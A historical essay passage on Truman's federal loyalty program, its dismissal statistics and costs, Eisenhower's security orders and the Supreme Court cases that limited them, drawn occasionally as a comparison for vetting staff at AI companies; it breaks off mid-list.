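Defenders of item (f) could point out that front organizations existed. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) describes the "united front" policy of Communist parties in the late 1930s, under which members were to join liberals and reformers in common causes, such as campaigns against employment discrimination. A group with a harmless name could therefore be doing the party's work. Defenders could also say that investigators had little other evidence, because secret members would not admit their membership and the party would not hand over its rolls.

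Truman had called membership only "one piece of evidence," and in some cases boards treated it that way. Schmidt kept her job in 1951. Drayton, a federal employee who belonged to the International Workers Order, a listed fraternal insurance society, lost at first, but the Loyalty Review Board reversed the decision and he went back to work.

This defense is partly right, since a tie to a listed organization did not automatically lead to dismissal under Truman. But it could be the government's whole case, as it was against Schmidt, and the employee then had to produce any other evidence for the board to weigh. By 1955, Goldbloom writes, past or present membership had become "an almost absolute bar" to federal employment.

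The united front also made membership weaker evidence of disloyalty. The more Communists joined liberal causes, the more liberals there were in each suspect group. Yet in Rackow's account, Martin Dies, who chaired the House Committee on Un-American Activities, implied that if one member of a group was a Communist, the others must be Communists or sympathizers. During the war he gave the Attorney General the names of 1,121 people he considered disloyal, and only two lost their jobs. That number may be too low, because the Roosevelt administration distrusted Dies and the result looked like a whitewash to Congress. But even if a hundred times as many were disloyal, more than four in five of the people he named were loyal.

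One board had to deal with the problem of secrecy in the case of Emily Geller. According to the FBI's file, quoted in *The Case of Emily Geller* (Bernstein, 1989), two informants had said that she was general secretary of the Communist Party underground. When the FBI questioned them again, they could not establish this from any record. They had inferred it from her "established pattern of association" with people they knew to be Communists.

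Early in 1949 the regional loyalty board that had ruled against Bailey a few months before asked the FBI what "established pattern" meant. Hoover's representative replied that any more detail would endanger the informants, and that members of the underground took great care to conceal what they did. The board members thanked him. One of them, a Mr. Blair, was apparently the man who had questioned Bailey about segregated blood. By then the Loyalty Review Board had sent the case back to them twice.

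At Geller's hearing, a board member named Martin asked one of her co-workers whether a Communist the party had placed in the government would "openly associate with other communists." Martin evidently thought not, saying that such a person might show every outward sign of being a loyal American. The witness compared this to being asked about a ghost in the doorway and said, "It may be there; I can't see it."

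Martin's reasoning undercut the FBI's. The informants suspected Geller because she associated with Communists, but Martin believed a real agent would avoid doing so openly. If a board accepts both ideas, an employee is a suspect whether or not she has Communist friends.

Martin was probably right about trained agents, and if so, item (f) was counterproductive for finding them. A tie to a listed group is evidence that someone is an agent only if agents are more likely than loyal employees to have one. Suppose that 5 percent of loyal employees and half of the open Communists in government had such a tie. Finding a tie would then multiply the odds that a person was an open Communist by ten (50 divided by 5). But if agents were careful and only 1 percent of them had a tie, finding a tie would divide the odds that the person was an agent by five. On these numbers, item (f) would work fairly well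 on open Communists, of whom Clark had counted about two dozen, but would steer investigators away from agents.

The numbers would be different if agents had joined such groups when they were young, before they went underground. An old membership might then be the only trace an agent had left. That possibility is the best argument for asking about past memberships, and it would justify a closer look at people who had them. But many loyal people had joined the same groups in the same years, so investigators would still have needed some other fact to distinguish the agents from them.

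## Did the loyalty program find spies, and what did it cost?

Truman's loyalty program exposed no spies, as far as the public record shows, and a few hundred federal employees lost their jobs because of it. Histories often give much larger totals, mainly because they include the first years of the program that replaced it in 1953.

### From two million names to a few hundred dismissals

The older checks had also removed or turned away few people. According to *Disloyalty Among U.S. Officials* (Northern Advocate, 1947), a newspaper dispatch about a Civil Service Commission report, 24 officials resigned or lost their jobs over loyalty from January 1946 to March 1947, and the government turned away 42 applicants. The Commission classed 47 of these 66 people as Communists.

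Time's *Some Were Disloyal* summarized an early progress report on the program by Attorney General Clark, who declared 2,110,521 employees loyal "beyond question." Another 6,344, or about one in 330, had needed further investigation by the FBI. Of these, 883 had resigned, and 44 only shared a name with a suspect. Loyalty boards had decided 1,092 cases and found 59 employees disloyal. Time reported that the 883 had resigned to avoid a hearing, but the number of resignations doesn't show why people left.

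The best figures for the whole program come from the Civil Service Commission's annual reports, compiled in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026). From 1948 to 1953 the departments handled 13,086 cases. The employee resigned before a decision in 2,162 of them. The departments decided 10,116 in the employee's favor and only 210 against, and the rest were still open when the Commission reported. Few cases seem to have reached a hearing. The State Department's board made 958 decisions, sent out 285 interrogatories and held 97 hearings, according to a document published by the department's Office of the Historian.

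The Loyalty Review Board decided 415 appeals, ruling for the employee in 181 and against in 234. The total is almost twice the number of adverse decisions the departments made. Handler attributes the difference to the Board's habit of calling up cases that employees had already won. Appeals from the Commission's regional boards, which heard cases like Bailey's, may be another reason.

An employee's chances on appeal depended heavily on the year. In 1949 and 1950, employees won 111 of 193 decisions. In 1953, under the "reasonable doubt" standard and a new chairman, they won 14 of 76. Richardson, who ran the Board in the earlier years, wrote in 1951 that boards cleared people in the "over-whelming majority of cases." He was a conservative Republican who had served in the Hoover administration, but according to Time, his critics in Congress came to question his loyalty too.

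Other published totals cover different years or count different people. *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (Press, 1951), a New Zealand newspaper item, gives the Review Board's count after four years. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) counts suspensions. In *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, Lay (1954) sent the National Security Council a Civil Service Commission report on the first seven months of President Eisenhower's successor program. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* gives the largest totals, taken from a book on Truman and civil liberties.

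| Source | Period | Program | Removed | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | March 1947 to April 1951 | Truman's | 308 | 3,103 |
| The Harvard Crimson | 1947 to 1952 | Truman's loyalty and security programs | 414 (suspended) | not given |
| Handler | 1948 to 1953 | Truman's | 210 (before appeals) | 2,162 |
| Lay | May 28 to December 31, 1953 | Eisenhower's | 1,086 | 1,400 |
| Truman Library | 1947 to 1956 | Both | about 2,700 | about 12,000 |

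The familiar figure of "about 300" dismissals covers only Truman's program, and the Loyalty Review Board announced it two days after Truman loosened the standard of proof. The program's 3,103 resignations probably include people who left during an FBI investigation, before their cases reached a loyalty board. The figure of 2,700 dismissals also covers three years of Eisenhower's program, when most of them must have taken place. Handler credits the Review Board's procedures with keeping the number down to 2,700, but Eisenhower's program ran without the Board, which he had abolished.

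The Eisenhower totals also include many people whose cases had nothing to do with disloyalty. Of the 2,486 people in Lay's count, fewer than 500 had information about subversive ties in their files. Rackow describes how reporters and Democrats pressed the administration to explain such figures in what became known as the "numbers game." Philip Young, the chairman of the Civil Service Commission, could not tell a Senate committee whether any of the people with subversive information in their files were Communists. The State Department reported 590 dismissals of security risks, but the Commission credited it with 117 cases. The Air Force's chief security officer offered to bet that up to 95 percent of the dismissals credited to his service were really for unsuitability. A later Commission count, given in Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty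 Program*, listed 8,008 departed "security risks," of whom 5,912 left for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

### How investigators found the real agents

The Week's *Removing 'the enemy within'* reports that 25,000 in-depth investigations over the decade after 1947 found "not a single spy." That seems right for Truman's program.

Several officials whom defectors accused had left the government before Truman signed the order. Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, left in 1945. Harry Dexter White moved from the Treasury to the International Monetary Fund in 1946. Alger Hiss left the State Department around the beginning of 1947, more than seven years after Whittaker Chambers, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, had named him to a government official. Historians still argue about what some of these men did, particularly White and Currie.

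FBI agents had already interviewed White in March 1942. According to the official account in Time's *The White Case Record*, he spent more of the interview denouncing investigations of government employees than giving the agents facts. He also complained that a congressional committee chairman was not "one-tenth as patriotic as I am." The FBI learned far more from Bentley in 1945.

The Venona codebreakers could read Soviet telegrams only because the Soviets mistakenly used some encryption keys twice. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added a string of random numbers, called the key, from a pad. Nobody can break a message if its key is used only once, but in early 1942 the Soviet makers of the pads printed some pages twice. If two messages, with code numbers *a* and *b*, used the same key *k*, an analyst could subtract one from the other to get (*a* + *k*)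 − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*. The result depended only on the two texts, and from it the codebreakers could slowly work out common words and phrases.

The telegrams mostly used cover names, so the FBI had to match details in them, such as a journey or a change of job, to real people. Late in 1948 this led to Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, which compiled the Attorney General's List. FBI agents arrested her the following March while she was with a Soviet official, but she avoided prison after appeals courts objected to the FBI's methods. In 1949 the telegrams exposed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos on the British team, and his confession led the FBI, in stages, to Julius Rosenberg. A man identified through the telegrams then told the FBI that William Weisband had once been his Soviet contact. Weisband worked for the Army codebreakers and had probably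 warned Moscow about their success.

Coplon and Weisband both held federal jobs during the loyalty program, but the leads to them came from the telegrams. The boards could not have used such evidence, because the project was too secret. It is also fair to judge the program by its declared purpose, which was to keep disloyal people out of the government, not only to catch spies.

The loyalty boards did hear the case of one of Bentley's alleged sources, William Remington, a Commerce Department economist who she said had given her information during the war. A regional board ruled against him in 1948, but Bentley did not appear at his appeal, and the Loyalty Review Board cleared him in February 1949. The Board might have decided differently if it had been able to question her. A jury later convicted Remington of perjury.

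Joseph Petersen, a codebreaker at the National Security Agency, was a better example for defenders of Eisenhower's program. Harkness and Harkness (1956), in *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, cite him as proof that rechecking cleared employees was worthwhile. He had passed his loyalty check under Truman. After Eisenhower's election, the agency received allegations about Petersen's private life, rechecked him and found that secret documents were missing. He admitted taking them, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison for misusing classified information. He had passed some of it to two employees of a foreign government.

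That government was the Netherlands, an American ally, so a test of Communist ties would have been little use against him. The agency caught him by following up a report about one person with extraordinary access and noticing that documents were missing. His case supports continued checks on people who handle the most dangerous secrets, but only weakly supports investigating every federal employee's politics.

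### Could the program have driven spies out?

A loyalty program can work without catching anyone, because an agent may resign for fear of an investigation or never apply for fear of failing a background check. Some of the thousands who resigned under Truman could have been agents. The Commission's report that Lay circulated similarly argues that the number of hearings was a poor measure of the successor program's success, because many employees resigned once they learned that investigators had unfavorable information.

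The argument is strongest on recruitment. Soviet intelligence had found many of its American agents and couriers through the Communist Party. Once party membership could get a federal employee fired, the party was much less useful for placing agents in the government. The party also shrank. Harkness and Harkness put it at about 21,000 members in the mid-1950s, compared with at least 50,000 before the war. But prosecutors were jailing its leaders in those years and FBI informants had joined its cells, so nobody can say how much of the decline the loyalty program caused.

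The timing is another reason not to give the program much credit. Moscow broke off contact with many of its American sources after Bentley defected in late 1945, about sixteen months before Truman signed the order.

A spy can lose a government job without being exposed. Early in 1945 the Army Signal Corps dismissed Julius Rosenberg, a civilian engineer, because of his Communist Party membership. The political check had picked out a real agent, but the Army did not discover that he was spying, and he remained free for another five years.

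The program's statistics can't show how many spies it missed or deterred. They include undetected spies among the cleared employees, and they don't distinguish spies who resigned from liberals who resigned out of fear. They also omit people who never applied, whether those people were spies or capable, loyal candidates who didn't want strangers asking about their friends.

J. Edgar Hoover believed the boards had cleared dangerous people. According to Harkness and Harkness, in January 1953 he gave the incoming attorney general, Herbert Brownell, the names of eight officials cleared under Truman whom he considered the "most critical" cases. He also reported unfavorable information about 17,816 other workers whom the boards had cleared or whose cases had ended without the FBI being told the result. But an FBI file could contain a serious lead or a neighbor's guess, so these numbers are a better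 measure of the FBI's suspicions than of infiltration.

### Careers, expertise and caution

Handler notes that most of the people the program dismissed held relatively low-level jobs. One was James Kutcher, a Veterans Administration employee who had lost both legs in the Second World War. The Week reports that he was fired for belonging to the Socialist Workers Party, a tiny group that opposed Stalin.

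Many more people were investigated and kept their jobs. Storrs (2015), in *The Social Origins of the Second Red Scare in the United States*, puts their number in the tens of thousands for 1947 to 1956. These employees tried to keep the investigations secret, because even a cleared employee could suffer for having been a suspect. Lloyd Garrison, a former head of the National Labor Relations Board quoted by Handler, thought such a person was "deeply damaged for a long, long time to come, perhaps forever."

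Gay employees suffered especially badly under the successor program. Officials had already been forcing them out under Truman, but Eisenhower's 1953 order made "sexual perversion" an explicit ground for removal. In the first seven months of Eisenhower's program, 207 of the people who resigned or lost their jobs had information about "sexual perversion" in their files, according to the report Lay circulated. Harkness and Harkness give a total of 788 by the mid-1950s. The Week puts the number fired or forced to resign at up to 10,000, but gives no dates for that estimate. Any count is probably incomplete, since people who resigned quietly had strong reason to hide why.

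Officials argued that gay employees were open to blackmail. Harkness and Harkness describe Soviet agents luring Americans in Germany into homosexual encounters and photographing them with hidden cameras. The danger may well have been real, but the policy made it worse. A man who would lose his job if his employer learned he was gay had a strong reason to do what a blackmailer asked and not to report the approach.

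The State Department lost much of its knowledge of China. John S. Service was a diplomat who had reported from there during the war. The department cleared him repeatedly, and in July 1951 it again found him neither disloyal nor a security risk. The Loyalty Review Board held its own hearing that November and found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the department dismissed him in December.

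The Board had some grounds for suspicion, because in 1945 Service had lent copies of his reports to the editor of a left-wing magazine, which was at least a serious indiscretion. But the Board seems to have been poorly equipped to judge his work. In an interview published by The Foreign Service Journal (2014), Service recalled that a member of its staff, "a real know-nothing type," had asked about his many references to "C-C." He was presumably writing about the CC Clique, a faction of China's anti-Communist Nationalist party.

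The Board also ruled against John Carter Vincent, another China specialist whom the department had cleared. The historian Clay Risen, cited by The Week, suggests that the experts who were driven out might have argued against American intervention in Vietnam, though nobody can know whether presidents would have listened. A more certain effect was that diplomats could see what might happen to someone who reported that Communists were winning.

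In *The Second Red Scare and the Unmaking of the New Deal Left*, Storrs (2013) finds similar caution among officials who worked on domestic policy. The book follows the investigations of Leon Keyserling, who chaired Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, and his wife, Mary Dublin Keyserling, an economist at the Commerce Department. Storrs argues that under this pressure they disowned their earlier left-wing views and presented themselves as Cold War liberals. Handler finds it convincing that fear also led officials who were never investigated to argue less for certain policies.

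This kind of harm is hard to measure because an official who decides not to write a memorandum leaves no record. People also sincerely changed their minds during the Cold War. The Week suggests that the purge helped remove universal health care from mainstream debate, but doctors' organizations and conservatives in Congress were also fighting it. Storrs's evidence is stronger because she can compare what particular people wrote before and after they came under investigation.

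Checking everybody also used money that could have paid for closer checks on the most sensitive posts. In 1953, according to the report Lay circulated, a routine check of records and references cost about $5 and a full field investigation about $230. The Commission had completed 159,856 checks for nonsensitive posts at a cost of at least $800,000, enough to pay for nearly 3,500 full investigations. The Navy had 100,175 sensitive positions but required full investigations for only 1,500 of them. The Commission thought many more sensitive posts across the government needed full investigations, but saw no immediate way to pay for them.

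## How did the program end, and what did the courts forbid?

Executive Order 9835 stayed in force for six years, until President Eisenhower revoked it and started a broader program. No court struck down Truman's order. Employees won a run of Supreme Court cases in the 1950s, most of them after the revocation, but in most of their victories the justices ruled only that an official had exceeded his powers under a statute, an order or a regulation. A president or Congress could fix that by granting the power expressly, and Eisenhower largely did so after one of the rulings.

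### From loyalty to security risk

Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450*, issued on April 27, 1953, revoked Truman's order effective thirty days later and gave the Loyalty Review Board 120 days to finish its pending cases. It required departments to make sure that employing each person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security." Departments could now dismiss people whose loyalty nobody questioned, whereas Truman's 1951 standard had required at least a reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty.

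The new criteria included lying on a form, heavy drinking, drug addiction, serious mental illness, "sexual perversion" and any facts suggesting that someone could put pressure on the employee. Some of these are sensible to ask about when a person handles secrets. But the order combined loyalty, suitability and security risk in a single judgment, and the public often assumed that anyone who failed was a suspected Communist.

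Eisenhower also broadened the political criteria. Truman's item (f) had covered only groups that the Attorney General had designated. The 1953 version covered any totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive group, designated or not. "Sympathetic association" now also applied to individuals, including revolutionists and representatives of unfriendly foreign nations, and the order did not require the employee to know what they were. The Justice Department continued to supply the List.

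The new order was more sensible than the old one in one respect, because it tied the depth of an investigation to the harm a person in that job could do. It required a full field investigation for every "sensitive" position, but even the least sensitive jobs required a records check and written inquiries to police, schools and former employers. A 1950 act had allowed the heads of certain departments to suspend people at once and dismiss them with no appeal outside the department, and the order extended that act to the whole government.

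Departments also had to review the case of everyone who had undergone a full field investigation under Truman, including employees whom loyalty boards had cleared. If the earlier standard had been less strict, they had to decide the case again. This is presumably why Ruth Schmidt faced charges a second time in 1954. Eisenhower also told the Civil Service Commission to keep studying the program and to look for unfair treatment of employees as well as gaps in security. His order remained in force, with many amendments, until 2017.

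### Bailey's tie

Dorothy Bailey's lawsuit was the best chance for a ruling on Truman's program itself. Her lawyers argued that the order required "evidence" and that secret reports did not qualify. Judge Prettyman, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in 1950, agreed that no court would call the reports evidence, but thought Truman had meant "information."

Prettyman then rejected Bailey's constitutional arguments. The Sixth Amendment gives people a right to confront their accusers, but only in criminal prosecutions. The Fifth forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and in his view a government job was none of these. He answered her First Amendment argument by pointing out that presidents had been dismissing people over their politics since John Adams. He acknowledged that the result was harsh, but told Bailey's supporters to take their case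 to Congress and the President.

Prettyman did reject the three-year bar on rehiring Bailey. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that a law cutting off the pay of three named officials because of what Congress thought of their political beliefs was a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes particular people without a trial. The Constitution forbids such acts. Prettyman read the case to mean that permanent exclusion from government service was a punishment, and reasoned that a three-year exclusion differed only in degree. He added that a general rule against rehiring anyone in Bailey's position for three years might well be valid, but that her boards had erred by imposing the bar on her individually.

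On April 30, 1951, the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Bailey v. Richardson* "by an equally divided Court." Justice Tom Clark, the former Attorney General, took no part, and the other eight justices split four to four. The tie left the lower court's judgment and Bailey's dismissal in place but set no precedent, and the justices gave no reasons. Two days earlier, Truman had replaced the standard that the loyalty boards had applied to her.

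### Three groups challenge the List

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath*. The refugee charity had sued, as had the National Council of American-Soviet Friendship and the International Workers Order, an insurance society with 185,000 members. All three described themselves as lawful charitable, educational or insurance organizations and challenged their designation as Communist.

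The government lost the case because it chose to seek dismissal instead of disputing the groups' descriptions of themselves. It argued that the groups had no legal claim even if everything in their complaints was true, which meant admitting the descriptions for the purposes of the case. Justice Burton concluded that the designations were "patently arbitrary," since on the admitted facts the Attorney General might as well have listed the American Red Cross. Truman's order required an "appropriate" determination, so it did not authorize an arbitrary one.

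The groups won by five votes to three, but each of the five justices wrote his own opinion, and none had a majority. Justice Burton's opinion, which only Justice Douglas joined, expressly left open whether the loyalty program was valid. Justices Black, Frankfurter and Douglas thought that the Constitution entitled the groups to notice and a hearing. Black also denied that the executive could publish such a list, even after a hearing.

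Douglas made the most useful suggestion for anyone designing a vetting program today. He thought security was a real problem, but only where people had access to secrets, made critical policy or could commit sabotage. In those areas he would have let department heads transfer an employee on "no more than a suspicion." He objected to declaring someone disloyal and unfit for every government job. He pointed out that the British used their loyalty procedure only in sensitive areas, to decide whether a person was suitable for a particular post.

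The ruling left the groups on the List. The justices sent the cases back for a trial court to determine whether the groups were Communist. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was still dealing with the cases a year later, in *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1952). In 1953 the Justice Department introduced a procedure for contesting a designation, but by then the publicity had already harmed the groups.

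### Peters, Cole and Service

In the next three cases, the justices could have ruled on secret informants or on the program as a whole, but each time they ruled on narrower grounds. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955), the Yale professor's lawyers wanted the Court to decide whether the government could condemn him on the word of people he could not question. The Court ruled instead that the Loyalty Review Board had no power to take up his case after his own agency had cleared him. Peters had the finding erased from his record but did not get his job back, because his appointment would have expired by then anyway.

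*Cole v. Young* (1956) did more to limit Eisenhower's program. Kendrick Cole was a veteran and a federal food and drug inspector. His department dismissed him under Executive Order 10450 for associating with alleged Communists and an allegedly subversive group. The Court ruled that the 1950 act allowed summary dismissals only for "national security," which it took to mean protecting the nation from subversion or foreign attack, not the general welfare. Eisenhower had therefore been wrong to extend the act's powers to every government job. Nobody had found that a food and drug inspector could endanger national security, so Cole kept the legal protections given to veterans.

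This ruling interpreted a statute, which Congress could have changed, but the reasoning is also sound as policy. In a later case, the justices quoted their remark from *Cole* that such dismissals were hard to justify for employees who could not bring about "any discernible adverse effects on the Nation's security." The government could still use its summary powers in sensitive jobs.

John S. Service, the China specialist, won his case in 1957. The Loyalty Review Board's finding against him no longer counted after *Peters*, but the government also relied on the "absolute discretion" Congress had given the Secretary of State to dismiss people, which Secretary Dean Acheson had used against Service. In *Service v. Dulles*, the Court held unanimously that Acheson was bound by his own department's regulations, which did not allow him to dismiss an employee whom the department's officials had properly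 cleared. The regulations were binding even though they gave employees more protection than Congress required. Service returned to work but never again had much influence on policy toward China.

### The engineer whose company needed his clearance

William Greene's position was closer to that of AI staff, because he worked for a private company. He joined the Engineering and Research Corporation in Maryland in 1937 as a junior engineer and draftsman, and rose to vice president and general manager. The company made equipment for the armed forces, including a flight simulator and a rocket launcher for which Greene received much of the credit. It had agreed to keep out anyone the military did not clear. Greene had received three clearances since the war, two for Top Secret information.

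In December 1951 a military board revoked Greene's security clearances. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the board relied on information that between 1943 and 1947 he had associated with Communists, visited Soviet officials and attended a dinner given by an alleged Communist front. At a hearing in January 1952, Greene explained that the suspicious friends were his former wife's, and that political disagreements with her had helped end the marriage. He had visited the Soviet embassy, as others had, to sell his employer's products. Senior executives confirmed this, and the government never questioned their clearances. Within a week of the hearing, the appeal board restored his access to Secret work.

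Fifteen months later the Secretary of the Navy read the file and reversed the decision without a hearing. The company asked to discuss it, and the Navy replied that this would "serve no useful purpose." The rules required the company only to exclude Greene from classified work, not to fire him. But a general manager had nothing left to do without access to that work, so the company let him go. A senior AI researcher who lost access to her company's models could be in much the same position.

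Greene got another hearing a year after he lost his job. By then he was working as an architectural draftsman for $4,700 a year, down from $18,000, because no aeronautics company would hire an engineer who couldn't get a clearance. The government again called no witnesses, and the board used confidential reports that he never saw. The Supreme Court noted that such boards normally relied on an investigator's summary without questioning the investigator or the informants. The board ruled against Greene and refused to give detailed findings.

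In March 1956, almost three years after the Navy's decision, an official sent him the reasons. They included holding political views similar to his wife's, belonging to a suspect bookshop association and keeping Communist publications at home. The board also doubted that he had told the truth at the hearing. Lying there would be a good reason to refuse a clearance, but he could hardly answer the charge without the reports that contradicted him.

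The government argued that it had only protected its secrets, and that the loss of Greene's career was an indirect result. Chief Justice Warren did not accept that this prevented the courts from reviewing the case. He wrote that the Fifth Amendment protects a person's freedom to hold a private job and follow a profession without unreasonable government interference. The lower court in *Bailey* had found no such protection for a government job. Greene had a stronger claim because the government had interfered with his job at a private company that wanted to keep him.

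Warren also set out the general principle that when the government seriously injures someone for reasons that depend on disputed facts, it must show him the evidence so that he can try to disprove it. He thought this mattered most for testimony, because witnesses can misremember, lie or hold a grudge.

The Court ruled on narrower grounds than that passage, which many readers take for the ruling. It held that neither the President nor Congress had authorized the Defense Department to take away people's livelihoods without letting them confront and cross-examine their accusers. Because such a procedure was constitutionally doubtful, the justices would not infer approval from silence or from general laws about military secrets. Congress had paid for part of the program, but the justices did not consider that enough, because the money reimbursed workers for wages they lost while wrongly suspended.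 The Court expressly declined to decide whether the due process clause required a full hearing, although Annenberg Classroom's *Ability To Practice Chosen Profession Cannot Be Taken Away Without Due Process* reports that the clause required one.

Three of the justices in the majority agreed only that nobody had authorized the procedure, and did not say whether it was lawful. Only Clark dissented. Greene had to return to the U.S. Supreme Court to establish his claim to lost earnings, which he did in *Greene v. United States* (1964), eleven years after the company discharged him.

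### The order that answered Greene

Eisenhower supplied the missing authorization in *Executive Order 10865* (1960), reproduced by the Office of the Federal Register. It covers the employees of companies that handle classified information. Before finally denying or revoking a clearance, a department must normally give the person:

- a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits;
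- time to reply and prepare, and a chance to appear in person with a lawyer and present evidence;
- an opportunity to cross-examine people who have made adverse statements on disputed points;
- a written decision that gives the finding on each allegation.

Cross-examination has two exceptions. The first protects confidential informants who gather intelligence for the government, if naming them would substantially harm the national interest. The second covers people who cannot testify because of death, illness or some other cause that the head of the department considers sufficient. For this second exception, the department must also decide that the statement appears reliable and that ignoring it would substantially harm national security. A department that uses either exception must give the person under review a summary of the statement, take into account that he could not test it, and leave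 any adverse decision to the head of the department personally.

These rules would probably have helped Bailey, had they applied to government employees. An FBI informant inside the Communist Party could still have stayed anonymous, but a rival in her union who had passed on a suspicion would not obviously have qualified as someone engaged in gathering intelligence. The rules would have helped Schmidt less. She could have disputed what she did at the bookshop, but she could not have used cross-examination to challenge the shop's designation, because an applicant has no right to cross-examine anyone about how the government characterizes an organization.

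The order is also weaker than it first appears, because a department head can set aside all these procedures by deciding that national security does not allow them. Only the department head can make that decision, and it is final. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Groups Criticize President Eisenhower’s New Security Order for Defense Workers* reports the Workers Defense League's objection that the agency head, who could decide whether to allow cross-examination, became both prosecutor and judge. The complaint is fair, although requiring a senior official to take personal responsibility probably discourages casual use of the power.

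Perhaps the best provision of *Executive Order 10865* (1960) is that an adverse decision "shall in no sense be a determination as to the loyalty" of the person concerned. The government no longer has to accuse someone of disloyalty to deny him access to secrets, though employers can still draw their own conclusions. The order is still in use, and the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' copy includes amendments made more than forty years after it was issued.

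A year after the order, the U.S. Supreme Court showed that *Greene* gave little protection to someone who lost access to only one workplace. Rachel Brawner was a cook in a privately run cafeteria at a naval weapons factory in Washington. The base's security officer took away her badge, saying that she had not met the security requirements, and nobody would tell her why. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Court ruled five to four that the commander had authority to exclude her without a hearing. Her employer had offered her work elsewhere, and in the majority's view she had lost only the chance to work at one military site. The majority did not think the exclusion branded her as disloyal, but other people may doubt the loyalty of a cook who fails a security check for unstated reasons.

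### Knowing what a group is for

Greene and Brawner argued about procedure. Other cases concerned what a person's membership could prove, however fair the hearing. The most important early one was *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952). It arose when Oklahoma required its employees to swear that they did not belong, and had not belonged in the previous five years, to any group on the Attorney General's List, and some teachers at a state college refused.

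In *Wieman v. Updegraff*, the Supreme Court unanimously held Oklahoma's loyalty oath unconstitutional because it treated innocent and knowing members alike, though some might have joined a group without knowing its purposes or before the group changed. Clark, who had published the List as Attorney General, wrote the opinion. The ruling did not invalidate item (f) of Truman's order, which, unlike Oklahoma's oath, did not make membership an automatic bar to employment.

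In the 1960s the Supreme Court ruled that knowing of a group's illegal aims was not enough to justify penalizing a member. *Scales v. United States* (1961) allowed criminal punishment for membership in a group that advocated violent revolution, but only if the member was active, knew of its illegal aims and specifically intended to advance them. *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966) and *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967) extended the requirement of intent to public employment. *Keyishian* concerned New York teachers and a state law that allowed officials to draw on the Attorney General's List when compiling their own list.

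Under *Wieman*, the state could not have excluded Schmidt automatically for joining the bookshop if she didn't know it was a front. By 1967, it could not have done so even if she had known, unless she also meant to further an illegal aim. To exclude her, it would have needed evidence about her beyond her name on a membership roll.

In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court also struck down a law that made it a crime for Communists to serve as union officials, which Congress had passed to prevent political strikes. The majority said that Congress could not treat party membership as equivalent to the characteristics that make a person likely to start such a strike, and that a ban on members of a named group could be a bill of attainder even if it was meant to prevent harm rather than to punish.

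### A Communist in the shipyard

Eugene Robel was a machinist at a private shipyard in Seattle and a member of the Communist Party. He had worked there for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his membership. Under a 1950 law, once a final order required the party to register with the government, its members could not work in any "defense facility" that the Secretary of Defense had designated. The Secretary designated the shipyard in August 1962, and prosecutors charged Robel the following May. He faced up to five years in prison. After his arrest, a judge released him without bail. He went straight back to work at the shipyard and was still employed there when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

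Truman had vetoed the law, but Congress overrode him. He warned that its wording was so broad that it might penalize "loyal citizens" who were not Communists. That is also a fair criticism of item (f) in his own order. He also objected that publishing a list of defense facilities would give spies information they would otherwise spend years looking for. Congress later amended the law to keep the list secret, though each facility still had to post a notice.

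In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Court held that the ban violated the First Amendment right of association. The law applied whether or not a member was active, knew of the party's illegal aims or agreed with them, and whether or not his job was sensitive. Warren called this "guilt by association alone." A lower court had tried to save the law by applying it only to active members with illegal intentions, but the justices thought this would amount to rewriting it.

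Warren wrote in the ruling that Congress could still use narrowly drawn laws to keep people out of sensitive defense jobs if they would use those jobs for sabotage, and that the government could deny its secrets to people who would use them to harm the country. He noted that the Defense Department already screened contractors' employees under the 1960 order, but he did not rule on that system.

Justice Brennan agreed with the result for a different reason. He thought some facilities might be so essential that Congress could exclude every party member from them. But Congress had let the Secretary choose the facilities without any meaningful standard, and workers had no way to contest his choice. The Secretary's criteria were broad enough to cover most major industries. Brennan also pointed out that the Defense Department had screened some three million contractors' employees by 1956, which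 suggested that checking people individually was practical.

Justice White, joined by Justice Harlan, dissented. He argued that many party members probably were dangerous and that nobody could reliably identify them before they did damage. The majority seemed willing to let Congress bar Robel from a "sensitive" job as a potential threat, and White saw no reason Congress could not bar him from a critical shipyard on the same ground. The law covered only about one percent of industrial establishments, and Robel could work at any of the others.

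White's point about prediction is serious and resembles Clark's "even one" argument. A machinist could well sabotage a warship. But the ban, like item (f), was easiest to use against people who did not hide their ties, such as Robel. As far as the justices could tell, he was the only person the government tried to prosecute under the ban.

### The end of the Attorney General's List

The Attorney General's List lasted two decades longer than the loyalty program, although attorneys general stopped adding groups to it in 1955. In 1971 President Nixon tried to revive it by assigning a federal board to update it, but Congress soon stopped funding the board. On June 4, 1974, Nixon abolished the List with Executive Order 11785 and forbade agencies to use it for any purpose.

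The same order rewrote the membership criterion in Eisenhower's program. Investigators had been told to look for "membership in, or affiliation or sympathetic association with" a suspect group. They now had to look for knowing membership with the specific intent of furthering the group's aims, or for active participation. The group also had to practice or advocate unlawful violence to deny people their rights, or seek to overthrow the government by unlawful means. Nixon had written into the federal vetting rules much of what the justices had required in the 1960s.

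### Unconstitutional, unauthorized or undecided

Courts held these measures unconstitutional:

- excluding named officials from government service for their political beliefs (*Lovett*), and, in the appeals court, barring Bailey individually for three years;
- excluding public employees for membership in a group whose purposes they did not know (*Wieman*), or did not intend to further (*Elfbrandt*, *Keyishian*);
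- making it a crime for any Communist Party member to hold union office (*Brown*) or to work in a designated defense plant (*Robel*).

The Supreme Court held these only unauthorized:

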